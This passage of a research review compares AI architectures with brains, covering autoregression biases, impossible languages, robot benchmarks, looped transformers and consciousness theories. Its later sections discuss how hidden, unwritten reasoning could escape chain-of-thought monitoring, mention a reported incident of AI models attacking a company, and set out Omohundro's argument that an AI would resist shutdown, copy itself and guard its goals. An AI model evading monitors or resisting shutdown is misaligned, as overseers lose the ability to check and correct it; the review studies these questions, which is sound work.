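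*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 networks trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, using recordings of six people watching a television comedy. To set the chance level, the researchers shifted one recording in time against the other, because successive moments of a recording resemble each other and ordinary shuffling would have set the level too low. Networks that better captured general features of the recordings were more similar to each other, both in CKA and in shared neighbours.

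These better networks were also more similar to language models that processed descriptions of the same scenes, but only when similarity was measured with CKA. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for images and text, where the trend in shared neighbours survived best. Waehner and colleagues suggest that sensory details determine which moments of an EEG recording are close together, while meaning affects only the overall layout. They did not test this explanation, and their study was small, but their result is a reason to doubt that local agreement always survives best.

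None of these methods works for every pair of systems. CKA and shared neighbours require both systems to process the same items, or matching ones such as a photograph and its caption, so they can't be used to compare a network that designs proteins with one that recognises street scenes. A better test would be to train networks with several architectures and objectives on data that nobody selected for human interest, and compare them on inputs that all of them can process. Raugel and colleagues came closest with their satellite and cell images, but their three networks had the same architecture and objective, and the researchers compared them only on photographs of everyday things.

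## Language models: an unevolved architecture trained on human text

Language models are hard to use as evidence about whether networks come to resemble human minds. Their usual architecture, the transformer, is not a copy of any brain circuit, and no animal's survival has depended on predicting the next word of a text. But the models learn from text that people wrote. That text may be the reason a model resembles a person, while any differences may come from the architecture, the objective, or the things people never write down. The similarity between different language models doesn't settle this, because they learned from much the same text.

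The linguist Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have written, and saw no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both find prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) replied that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from a shark's brain. They expect more convergence than Resnik does, but agree that there will be differences.

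### Predicting traits from the training problem

Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes working out what problem a system developed to solve, and deriving its likely strengths and weaknesses from that. Biologists use the same approach. A bird called Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, so it should have a good memory for places. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food.

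For a network, the problem consists of the training task, the training data and the architecture. Karpathy's list of pressures on language models rests on similar reasoning, but McCoy and colleagues derived predictions that an experiment could refute:

- A model will do better at a task that is common in internet text than at an equally simple task that is rare.
- It will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
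- It will sometimes do better when the question is a probable piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

They expected these effects even in tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. The reason comes from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) = P(question | answer) × P(answer) / P(question).

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence that ended, absurdly, with "a bridge of their owl". Suppose a model with an imperfect grasp of the code gives the coded text a probability of 0.9 if the last word is "owl" and 0.05 if it is "own", and that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that position. Then "own" scores 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and "owl" scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the model should answer "own", as GPT-4 did. A model with a perfect grasp of the code would give the coded text a probability of zero if the last word were "own", so it would not matter how common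 "own" is. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's answers should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

### Ciphers and counting

Many of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding any of the 25 possible shifts takes the same kind of steps. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than the rest. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on web forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

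GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. With each of the other 22 shifts it decoded less than 3%, including 2% with a shift of 2. The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbles of unlikely words. When it failed badly on a rare shift, it often produced a famous quotation. A sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper came out as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the formula, because when a model gets almost no information from the question, its output depends mainly on how probable each answer is.

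The same influence appeared in counting. The researchers gave models lists of between 1 and 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. For lists of words, GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how often the correct number appears in internet text, and 0.70 with the size of the number. In one example, it correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to five models and often found peaks in accuracy at multiples of ten.

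People also misread unlikely words as likely ones, so a bias towards the expected is not alien in itself. The results for different cipher shifts are much less human. A person who can move letters by one place and by three can also move them by two, but GPT-4 seems to have learned particular ciphers instead of the general rule. Claude 3's accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, but it did well on some rare shifts, so training on next-word prediction does not always leave so large a gap. The training objective may not be the only cause, since McCoy and colleagues note that almost any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at common tasks.

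### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. If the weaknesses came from next-word prediction, training on a further objective might remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that this training removed some of them. The model was far better than its predecessors at rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

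Even near-perfect scores could hide a difference between common and rare tasks. When o1 had to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, it was always right. With the second letters, a much rarer task, it was right 99.9% of the time but wrote far more text before answering. It also sorted words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did substantially worse in reverse when every word in the list began with *i*. Both kinds of training had evidently affected its performance.

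These figures don't describe what language models can do now. Current models write and run programs as they work, and a short program decodes a shift of 2 as easily as a shift of 13. They have also produced new mathematical proofs, which are texts nobody had written before. Current models may still favour probable text when they work without such tools, but the tests on GPT-4 and o1 can't establish that. The results for o1 suggest that researchers should look for this bias in how much work a model needs as well as in its mistakes.

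### Impossible languages

Researchers can also study a network's inductive bias by measuring what it learns easily. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children have an inborn bias towards grammars built from nested phrases. This would explain why, for example, no known language has a rule that depends on counting words. In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that programs such as ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. If so, these networks lack a bias that has shaped every human language. If networks instead learn human languages more easily, a learner can have some of the right biases without an inborn grammar, and perhaps children need less inborn grammar than Chomsky argues.

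Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by training small copies of GPT-2 from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. English adds an *-s* to a verb when one person does something. In one of their languages, the marker comes four words after the verb:

| Language | Example |
|---|---|
| Control, close to English | He clean -s his very messy bookshelf. |
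| Altered | He clean his very messy bookshelf -s. |

Other versions reversed all or part of each sentence, or shuffled its words. Some shuffles were random, and others reordered all sentences of the same length in the same way.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Networks trained on English reached lower perplexities in fewer steps, and the random shuffles were the hardest to learn. Networks also learned the verb marker's ordinary position better than the position four words later. The main findings were the same when the researchers removed the part of the architecture that encodes word positions.

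These results suggest a bias towards locality, a preference for patterns in which words that help to predict each other are close together. This bias suits human language but may be just as useful for other data. It is also mild, since the networks still developed an orderly internal method for the counting rule.

Language models' greater difficulty in learning impossible languages may not extend beyond English. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 networks on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 89% of the time. Every version of Russian and Italian, real or altered, was also harder to learn than any version of the other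 seven languages. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 lacks the biases that make some languages impossible for people.

However, some of the 54 comparisons are less informative than others. One alteration only swapped the first and third words of each sentence, so most of the text stayed the same. The count also gives a tiny difference in the unexpected direction the same weight as a large one in the expected direction. Full reversal is a special case, because a perfect predictor would find a language exactly as predictable backwards as forwards. It is therefore unsurprising if a network learns both equally well, though such a network lacks whatever makes backwards speech hard for people. Ziv and colleagues also used different training settings from Kallini and colleagues, and acknowledge that this could have changed which language the networks learned better.

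Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that even the results for English support Chomsky. They say the hardest of Kallini and colleagues' languages were hard for reasons unrelated to grammar. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, and a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to learning many languages at once. GPT-2 learned several of the others almost as easily as English. On this reading, the network is biased against complexity and noise, but not against the structures that children supposedly cannot learn.

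This is a strong objection, but Bowers and Mitchell weaken it by citing the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a learner that does well on one type of data must do badly on others. The theorems average over all possible problems, so they do not imply that GPT-2 will have trouble with shuffled English in particular. The amount of training data is better evidence for their conclusion, since language models need many orders of magnitude more text than a child hears.

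In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues call language models useless for linguistics. They cite brain scans from a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, in which people learned real grammatical rules and invented ones based on word positions. Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the two kinds of rule.

In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the study by Kallini and colleagues, point out that every altered language in that study was harder to learn than English, not just two as Bowers and Mitchell had written. They accept that language models lack some human biases, but argue that the biases needed to learn a language can be soft preferences, many of them useful outside language, instead of fixed limits on which grammars a learner can consider. They also cite Musso and colleagues,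 but for a different result, that people learned the impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

Both sides can be right about that experiment, since people may learn two things equally well using different parts of the brain. But the result is a problem for the whole method of the network studies, which measure only how easily a network learns. If adults can learn an impossible language as easily as a real one, ease of learning doesn't separate possible from impossible languages in people either. Children might be different, but Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical.

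So far, small transformers have shown some preference for local patterns, which human languages share, but little sign of the resistance that children are thought to have to rules based on counting or reversed order. Kallini and Potts suggest changing the architecture to see whether this difference disappears. Many current models have, in effect, perfect recall of a long passage, and a network with a weaker memory might favour local patterns more strongly.

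### Putting a chosen bias in by training

Training, like architecture, can change a network's inductive bias. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths began with a prior, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible language before the learner sees any data. Their prior covered simple artificial languages built from operations such as repeating or nesting a sequence of symbols. They drew many languages from it and trained a standard recurrent network on them by meta-learning, with an outer loop that adjusted the network's starting weights.

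A network with a single weight shows why this works. Suppose each task is to multiply a number by 5, 6 or 7, and the network gets one example with the input 2. With the same gradient step as in the first section, the weight moves 40% of the way to the right value. If the weight starts at 1 and the task is to multiply by 7, one step takes it only to 3.4. If the outer loop has set the starting weight to 6, the average of the tasks, one step takes it to 6.4. The architecture and the learning rule are the same in both cases, but the second network's weight is within 1 of the right value for every task before it gets any data from that task.

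McCoy and Griffiths's network could learn new artificial languages from very few examples, much as a Bayesian model with the same prior would, and it could also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences. An identical architecture with random starting weights lacks this advantage. So a network's architecture alone does not determine its bias, and a designer could give one architecture either human-like or very unhuman expectations. Bowers and Mitchell object that the method does not make language models much more efficient with data. If they are right, this particular prior contains little of what helps children learn so fast, but a network's bias can still come from its starting weights.

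The training objective can also bias what a model learns. To turn "The dog that is barking can run" into a question, English speakers move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A learner could instead adopt the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb, which would produce "Is the dog that barking can run?" Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which recurrent networks learned a rule like this, based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained language models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and the models learned the rule based on sentence structure. The data therefore cannot explain why the networks learned different rules.

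### Old abilities and new ones

How easy a task is for people is also a poor guide to how easy it is for a machine. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or solve intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort even though they are extremely complicated. In his view, abstract thought seems harder than it is because it evolved so recently that human brains are still bad at it.

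The supply of data may also explain what language models do well and badly. People write down proofs, chess games and recipes, but hardly anyone writes down how firmly to grip a wet plate. An ability's evolutionary age and the supply of data about it often predict the same strengths and weaknesses, but the supply of data better explains two exceptions. Neural networks became very good at recognising objects once people had labelled enough photographs, even though this is an ancient ability. GPT-4 was unreliable at counting the items in a list, although counting is a recent skill and needs only a simple rule.

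Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of both old and new abilities, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in new rooms, each time starting from a fresh copy of those files. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

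| Task | Age of the ability in human ancestry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a goal | Ancient | Every model succeeded every time |
| Playing a given melody on a toy piano | Recent | Most models succeeded in most attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra in all ten |
| Adding a number on an abacus | Recent | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts |
| Putting a dish into a dishwasher | Grasping is ancient | All models together managed 5 dishes in 90 attempts |
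| Putting laundry into a washing machine | Grasping is ancient | No model got a single item into the machine |

The lower half of the table fits Moravec's observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines. Most children can put clothes into a machine years before they can read music. Walking is an exception, unless other software kept the robot balanced and the language model only had to steer. Some handling of objects also succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten attempts. Rigid parts in predictable places seem to be much easier for these models than loose cloth.

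Unlike any animal, the models could learn from practice without changing their weights, because the skill was stored in files that any number of copies could read.

The gap in old abilities is also closing quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every architecture designed to control robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

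Models have also begun to handle real cloth. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the robotics company XDOF had models control a real two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

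## Which features of a mind depend on its architecture

Brains and current AI systems store new skills in different places. They also differ in how long they can think before putting anything into words, whether anyone else can follow their reasoning, whether they run without interruption, and whether they can exist in many copies. Some of these differences come from architecture, and others from training, hardware or the way companies run their systems.

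### Memory and learning after deployment

People can remember a single event for decades, but they can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once. A transformer's attention layers store a key and a value for every token (a chunk of text, often a word or part of one) in the current session, so the model can look up the exact wording of something many thousands of words earlier. But as Karpathy noted, its weights are the same at the start of every session, so they store nothing from earlier ones.

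Frozen weights result mainly from the learning rule and from how companies deploy their models. The transformer architecture does not require them. A developer could run gradient descent on each day's conversations, but new learning tends to overwrite old. For example, if a network with a single weight learns to multiply by 3 and then trains on multiplying by 5, the weight moves to 5 and the first skill is lost. A large network has room for both skills, but gradient descent changes any weight if doing so reduces the current error, including weights that older skills rely on. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples with new ones, but this takes more computation, and they would have to test the changed model again.

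### Steps of thought before a written word

Signals can keep circulating between brain regions during silent thought, so a person can complete about 2,000 sequential steps in ten seconds at the speed of neurons.

A transformer passes each token up through a stack of blocks, say 40 of them. When block 10 processes a new token, its attention layer lets it use what blocks 1 to 9 computed about earlier tokens, but nothing that block 10 or any higher block computed. A chain of calculations can therefore move up the stack and on to later tokens but never back down, so it passes through at most 40 blocks, however long the text is. The only result that returns to the first block is the token the model writes at the end.

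This way back carries very little information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while the state of the top block may consist of thousands of numbers. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) increased the capacity by combining the previous token's top state with the token itself and feeding both back in. In a model with 40 blocks, a state can then pass through 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 blocks over 1,000 tokens without having to go through a written token. As Wang and colleagues point out, a standard transformer that writes 1,000 tokens also runs 40,000 blocks in sequence. But after every 40 blocks, it has to reduce its latest result to one token.

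Other designs fall between these extremes. A looped transformer runs the same blocks several times before it outputs a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives two examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 blocks twice, for a depth of 44, and ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 blocks four times, for a depth of 192. In a recurrent network whose layers each keep a separate state, a chain of computation can include one step for every token as well as one for every layer.

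| Design with 40 blocks or layers, over 1,000 tokens | Longest chain that can avoid written tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 40 blocks |
| Looped transformer that runs all its blocks four times | 160 blocks |
| Recurrent layers that each keep their own state | About 1,040 steps |
| State carried from the last block back to the first | 40,000 blocks |

Blocks are a rough unit, because each contains many smaller steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count simple operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two steps in a row, and adding 1,024 takes ten. They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of these operations between two points that people can read. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, they put it at no more than 11,662 steps, and doubling the length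 of the text adds only 20.

The length of the chain of steps matters because extra processors cannot speed up every problem. Several people can fill in an easy Sudoku together, since many of the blanks do not depend on each other. In a hard one, each number depends on others that someone has to find first. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that mathematics, physical simulation and planning all include problems like the hard Sudoku, and that a transformer cannot solve them in general in a single pass. It can if it writes out its steps, and recurrent or looped networks can too. The argument rests on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory and concerns the worst cases, so many everyday examples may still have shortcuts. Since writing can also supply the steps, the architecture mainly determines how much a model can work out without writing.

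### Measured gains and proposals

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, September 2026) proposes a network with 48 blocks that read the text and another 48 that carry a state forward from token to token. After 1,000 tokens, the state would have gone through 48,000 successive block computations, although the work per token would stay the same. Zhang writes that any gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

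*Latent Lattice Language Models* (Duggal, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which followed in November, gave each layer an extra state that persists from one token to the next. With 406 million weights and 20 billion tokens of training text, the model reached a perplexity of 14.40, lower than the 15.41 of a transformer of the same size. With the same two known improvements added to both models, the lattice model's perplexity was still lower, at 13.61 compared with 14.22. This is a solid gain in predicting text, but it doesn't establish that the model reasons in longer unwritten chains.

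Wang and colleagues trained networks with a billion weights and found that feeding the top layer's state back in helped about as much as training on 1.5 times as much text. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a newer design that also feeds back the outputs of individual layers. *StateLoop* (2026) reports that looped transformers with up to 1.4 billion weights predicted text better when each token kept an extra state between loops, and that the advantage grew with the number of loops.

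Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison, which kept the computation per token, the number of weights and the memory for earlier tokens about equal. In that comparison, looping saved an estimated 6.8% to 18% of the training compute.

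Looping also seems to help some abilities more than others. In one set of experiments that Raschka describes, reusing blocks improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much a network could memorise, because that depended on its number of distinct weights. In another, a looped model stopped improving on a test of common sense after about eight loops but kept improving at mathematics and programming with more. Knowledge and length of thought are therefore partly separate, and designers can increase one without the other.

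Carrying a state forward slows training, as it does in older recurrent networks. Wang and colleagues worked around this by running the whole text through the network again, with each token receiving the state that the previous token had in the run before. They used a single run for 75% of the training batches, two for 22% and three for 3%. Without the three-run batches, the network became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training.

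### Whether people can read the reasoning

Language models write out much of their thinking, whereas people do much of theirs silently, where others cannot check it. Developers read the models' written thinking, called the chain of thought, to find out what a model is doing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the chain of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

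Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why a model's written reasoning is usually readable. The model first learns to predict what people write, so words in its reasoning tend to keep their ordinary meaning. Later training that rewards correct answers gives the words a second purpose, and enough of it may shift their meaning. So training can make reasoning unreadable even if the architecture forces the model to write it down.

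A model that carries its internal state forward still writes text, but its reasoning doesn't have to pass through that text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which each written token sums up many consecutive steps. If a token covered 50 steps, a calculation of 1,000 steps would leave only 20 tokens to read. A system that saves its internal states and reuses them in later sessions could build on them indefinitely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore find no limit on its unwritten reasoning based only on the network's size and the length of the text, though such a limit still applies if the system saves only plain-language notes.

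Reasoning that a model doesn't write out may still be partly readable. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) describes a model that runs several internal streams of computation for each token. When the researchers translated the intermediate states into words, they found a range of candidates, such as "Apollo" or "located", which narrowed to one prediction in the final stream. The translated states show some of the possible predictions but don't explain the final one.

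Any measure of unwritten reasoning thus depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole passage at once, then revises it up to 48 times. If people can understand the drafts, the model's opaque serial depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model. If they cannot, it is roughly 48 times as large. In normal use the model stops revising early, which reduces that figure to about a third.

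Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule for deciding which of a model's outputs count as readable. An output counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed what the tokens stand for. Developers can apply the rule before training starts. By this measure, the opaque serial depth of open models has grown slowly and would keep growing slowly if developers only made standard transformers larger, but designs that carry their state forward could increase it enormously. The rule deliberately ignores most later training, so a model with low depth could still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

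This became a public dispute in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used looping. Several safety researchers told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would be a small change compared with the thousandfold difference in the table.

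OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Pachocki attributed the general trend to causes other than architecture, and Raschka sees no evidence that looping is responsible. Astra needs less text to reach a given accuracy, but so does GPT-5.6 Sol compared with the smaller Luna, and nobody takes that as a sign of hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues' feedback shortened the written reasoning of their base model, but Raschka notes that the effect disappeared after the model learned to follow instructions. Architecture can clearly affect readability in principle, but nobody has yet shown that it caused the decline in Astra.

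### Continuity and copies

Brain activity continues from before birth until death, even in dreamless sleep, whereas a language model computes only when there is a token to process. An operator could stop the model halfway through a sentence and restart it a week later from the same stored keys and values, and its calculations would continue as if no time had passed. The same is true of a recurrent network restarted from its stored state. The operator therefore decides whether a system runs without interruption, and could keep it running by, for example, feeding it a constant stream of camera images.

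Architecture determines what carries over from one moment to the next. In a standard transformer, what carries over is the written text and a growing store of finished calculations that later steps can read but not revise. Zhang's design would also carry a changing state through the user's question and the model's answer without a reset. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company that looks for alternatives to the transformer, has built a network that is closer to a brain in another way. The artificial neurons of its Continuous Thought Machine process an input over many internal steps and encode information by which groups of them are active in sync.

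Digital hardware makes it possible to run many copies of an AI at once. A transformer and a recurrent network are equally easy to copy, but a network built into analogue circuits, with weights that depend on the quirks of one chip, might be as hard to copy as a brain. Copies can also pool what they learn during training. If training on one copy's data would raise a weight by 0.2 and training on another's would raise it by 0.4, the developer can raise it by 0.3 in both. But copies share their blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent experts.

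Architecture affects how much memory each extra copy needs. Suppose a transformer has 40 blocks and stores 2,000 numbers per block for each token, at two bytes each. It then stores 160,000 bytes per token, so each session with 100,000 tokens needs 16 gigabytes in addition to the weights, which all sessions on a machine can share. Duggal and colleagues' 22-layer models need 45% less of this per-token storage than a 40-layer transformer. A recurrent network's state stays the same size however long the session lasts.

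### What theories of consciousness require

Architecture may also affect whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all. Researchers do not agree on a theory of consciousness, so each conclusion below holds only if the theory behind it is right.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. It holds that the brain's specialised modules work mostly on their own but compete for a small shared workspace, and that the winner's information becomes available to all the others. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* compares this to a staff meeting. To work this way, an architecture would need separate modules, a workspace too small to hold everything, and a way to broadcast its contents. Ordinary attention does not quite fit because it blends its options instead of choosing one. A standard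 transformer does choose each token it writes, and all later steps can use that token, but it has no obvious set of modules competing to make the choice. Even so, the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and colleagues found the hallmarks of a workspace in Perceiver, a Google DeepMind network for text, images and sound that nobody had designed as a workspace.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less. When a person sees something, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain. In Lamme's view, this sweep is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, even if the information never reaches a workspace and the person cannot report it. A single pass through a transformer is only a forward sweep. Looped transformers are harder to classify. Nanbeige sends its activity back to its first block, but one could also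 describe the same calculation as a forward sweep through 44 blocks, where the last 22 have the same weights as the first 22. Lamme's theory is about brains and does not specify which description to use.

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to physical cause and effect instead of computation. It scores how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole by finding the cut between them that would make the least difference. If part A affects part B but B never affects A, cutting the path from B to A changes nothing, so the score is zero. If each affects the other, any cut between them makes a difference. Under the theory, a system that scores zero is not conscious, so a physical network whose signals only move forward would not be conscious, however capable it was. Running a program with feedback would not necessarily make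 a computer conscious either, because the score depends on how the parts of the chip affect each other, and the same chip can run programs with or without feedback.

The theories can therefore disagree about a system even when everyone knows exactly how it works. A network with both feedback and a workspace could run as software on an ordinary chip or be built as a physical circuit with the same connections, and the two versions would give identical answers. If global workspace theory is right, both versions are conscious or neither is, but if integrated information theory is right, the circuit may be conscious while the software almost certainly is not. Removing the workspace but keeping the feedback would rule out consciousness under global workspace theory, but perhaps not under Lamme's theory.

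Supporters of the same theory also disagree about whether a workspace would make a machine conscious. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who worked out how neurons might form a workspace, thinks a machine with a true one would be conscious, at least if it could also monitor itself. Baars doubts it and considers consciousness a biological function. The computer scientist Stanley Franklin, who built a system based on Baars's theory, thought the workspace evolved to meet the needs of a body. He thought that copying the architecture would not be enough to make a system built for goals other than survival conscious, because the system would also need something like a life of its own.

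Experiments on people have not settled the dispute between two theories of consciousness, global workspace theory and integrated information theory. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories working with supporters of both theories, published tests on 256 people that challenged central predictions of each.

### The role of architecture, feature by feature

| Feature | Architectural cause | Strength of evidence |
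|---|---|---|
| Exact recall within a session | Attention keeps an entry for every token, while a recurrent state has a fixed size | Strong, since it follows from the design |
| Learning after deployment | Minor, since the learning rule and deployment matter more | Moderate |
| Steps without writing | Whether a state can return to earlier blocks | Strong for the limits; mostly small models for the benefits |
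| Readable reasoning | Whether long chains have to pass through text | Strong in principle; weak as an explanation of recent declines |
| Continuity over time | What carries over between tokens; operators decide whether the system keeps running | Strong for what carries over |
| Many copies at once | Affects only the cost, since digital hardware makes copying possible | Strong |
| Consciousness | A workspace, feedback or physical integration, depending on the theory | Weak, since the theories conflict |

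## Motives, values and how human-like to make an AI

We can infer little about a network's motives from its architecture. A network with perfect recall and a thousand copies could have the goal of folding proteins or of keeping itself running. According to one popular argument, an AI will have no drive to keep itself running, because nobody bred it to survive.

### The argument from evolution

Anthony Zador, who described the genomic bottleneck, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. In their view, people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, draws out a consequence: people might have to fear evolved visitors from a distant galaxy, but not machines of their own making. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

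1. Animals avoid death and compete for rank because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so.
2. Natural selection did not produce AI systems.
3. Nothing else would give an AI such drives, unless its developers put them in.
4. So an AI will lack these drives unless its developers put them in.

The claim about animals is well supported. It is also true that natural selection did not produce today's AI systems, but other selection pressures act on them, since companies build on models that sell and drop the rest. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that Darwinian selection also works in computers, and calls it a proven way to produce selfish creatures. But the result depends on who does the selecting. Wolves that avoided people did well in the wild, while dog breeders favoured tame animals. As long as developers can recognise a model that works against them,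 they have a strong reason not to build on it.

The claim that nothing else would produce survival drives is the weakest. An AI might have a reason to keep running whatever its goal is, or it might learn a survival drive from human writing.

### Survival as a means to other goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated them with a chess robot. If the robot picks the actions that lead to the most wins, it will resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. To win more games, it will also copy itself to other machines and take resources. It will protect its goal from changes too, because it would win fewer chess games if it came to prefer draughts.

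Omohundro expected all self-improving systems, whether built from neural networks, logical rules or evolved programs, to move towards one architecture, a consistent maximiser, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel between them without ever being better off.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name instrumental convergence to the idea that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with so many final goals in so many situations. An AI's only final goal could still be something as strange as counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom thought an AI's motives could be less human than an alien's, because the alien would have evolved and so might care about food, injury and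 offspring.

Valuing survival as a means is different from fearing death. Bostrom notes that software agents can copy themselves, so keeping one particular copy running may matter little to them, while keeping their goal intact matters more. Such an AI might accept its own deletion if another system with the same goal took over.

The strength of the reason to avoid shutdown also varies. Suppose a robot has to deliver one parcel and succeeds 95% of the time. If no one else can deliver it, shutdown cuts the chance of delivery from 95% to zero. If a second robot with a 94% success rate is standing by, shutdown lowers the chance by only 1 percentage point, and even a small risk of damage in a struggle would outweigh that loss. After the delivery, the robot has no reason to stay on.

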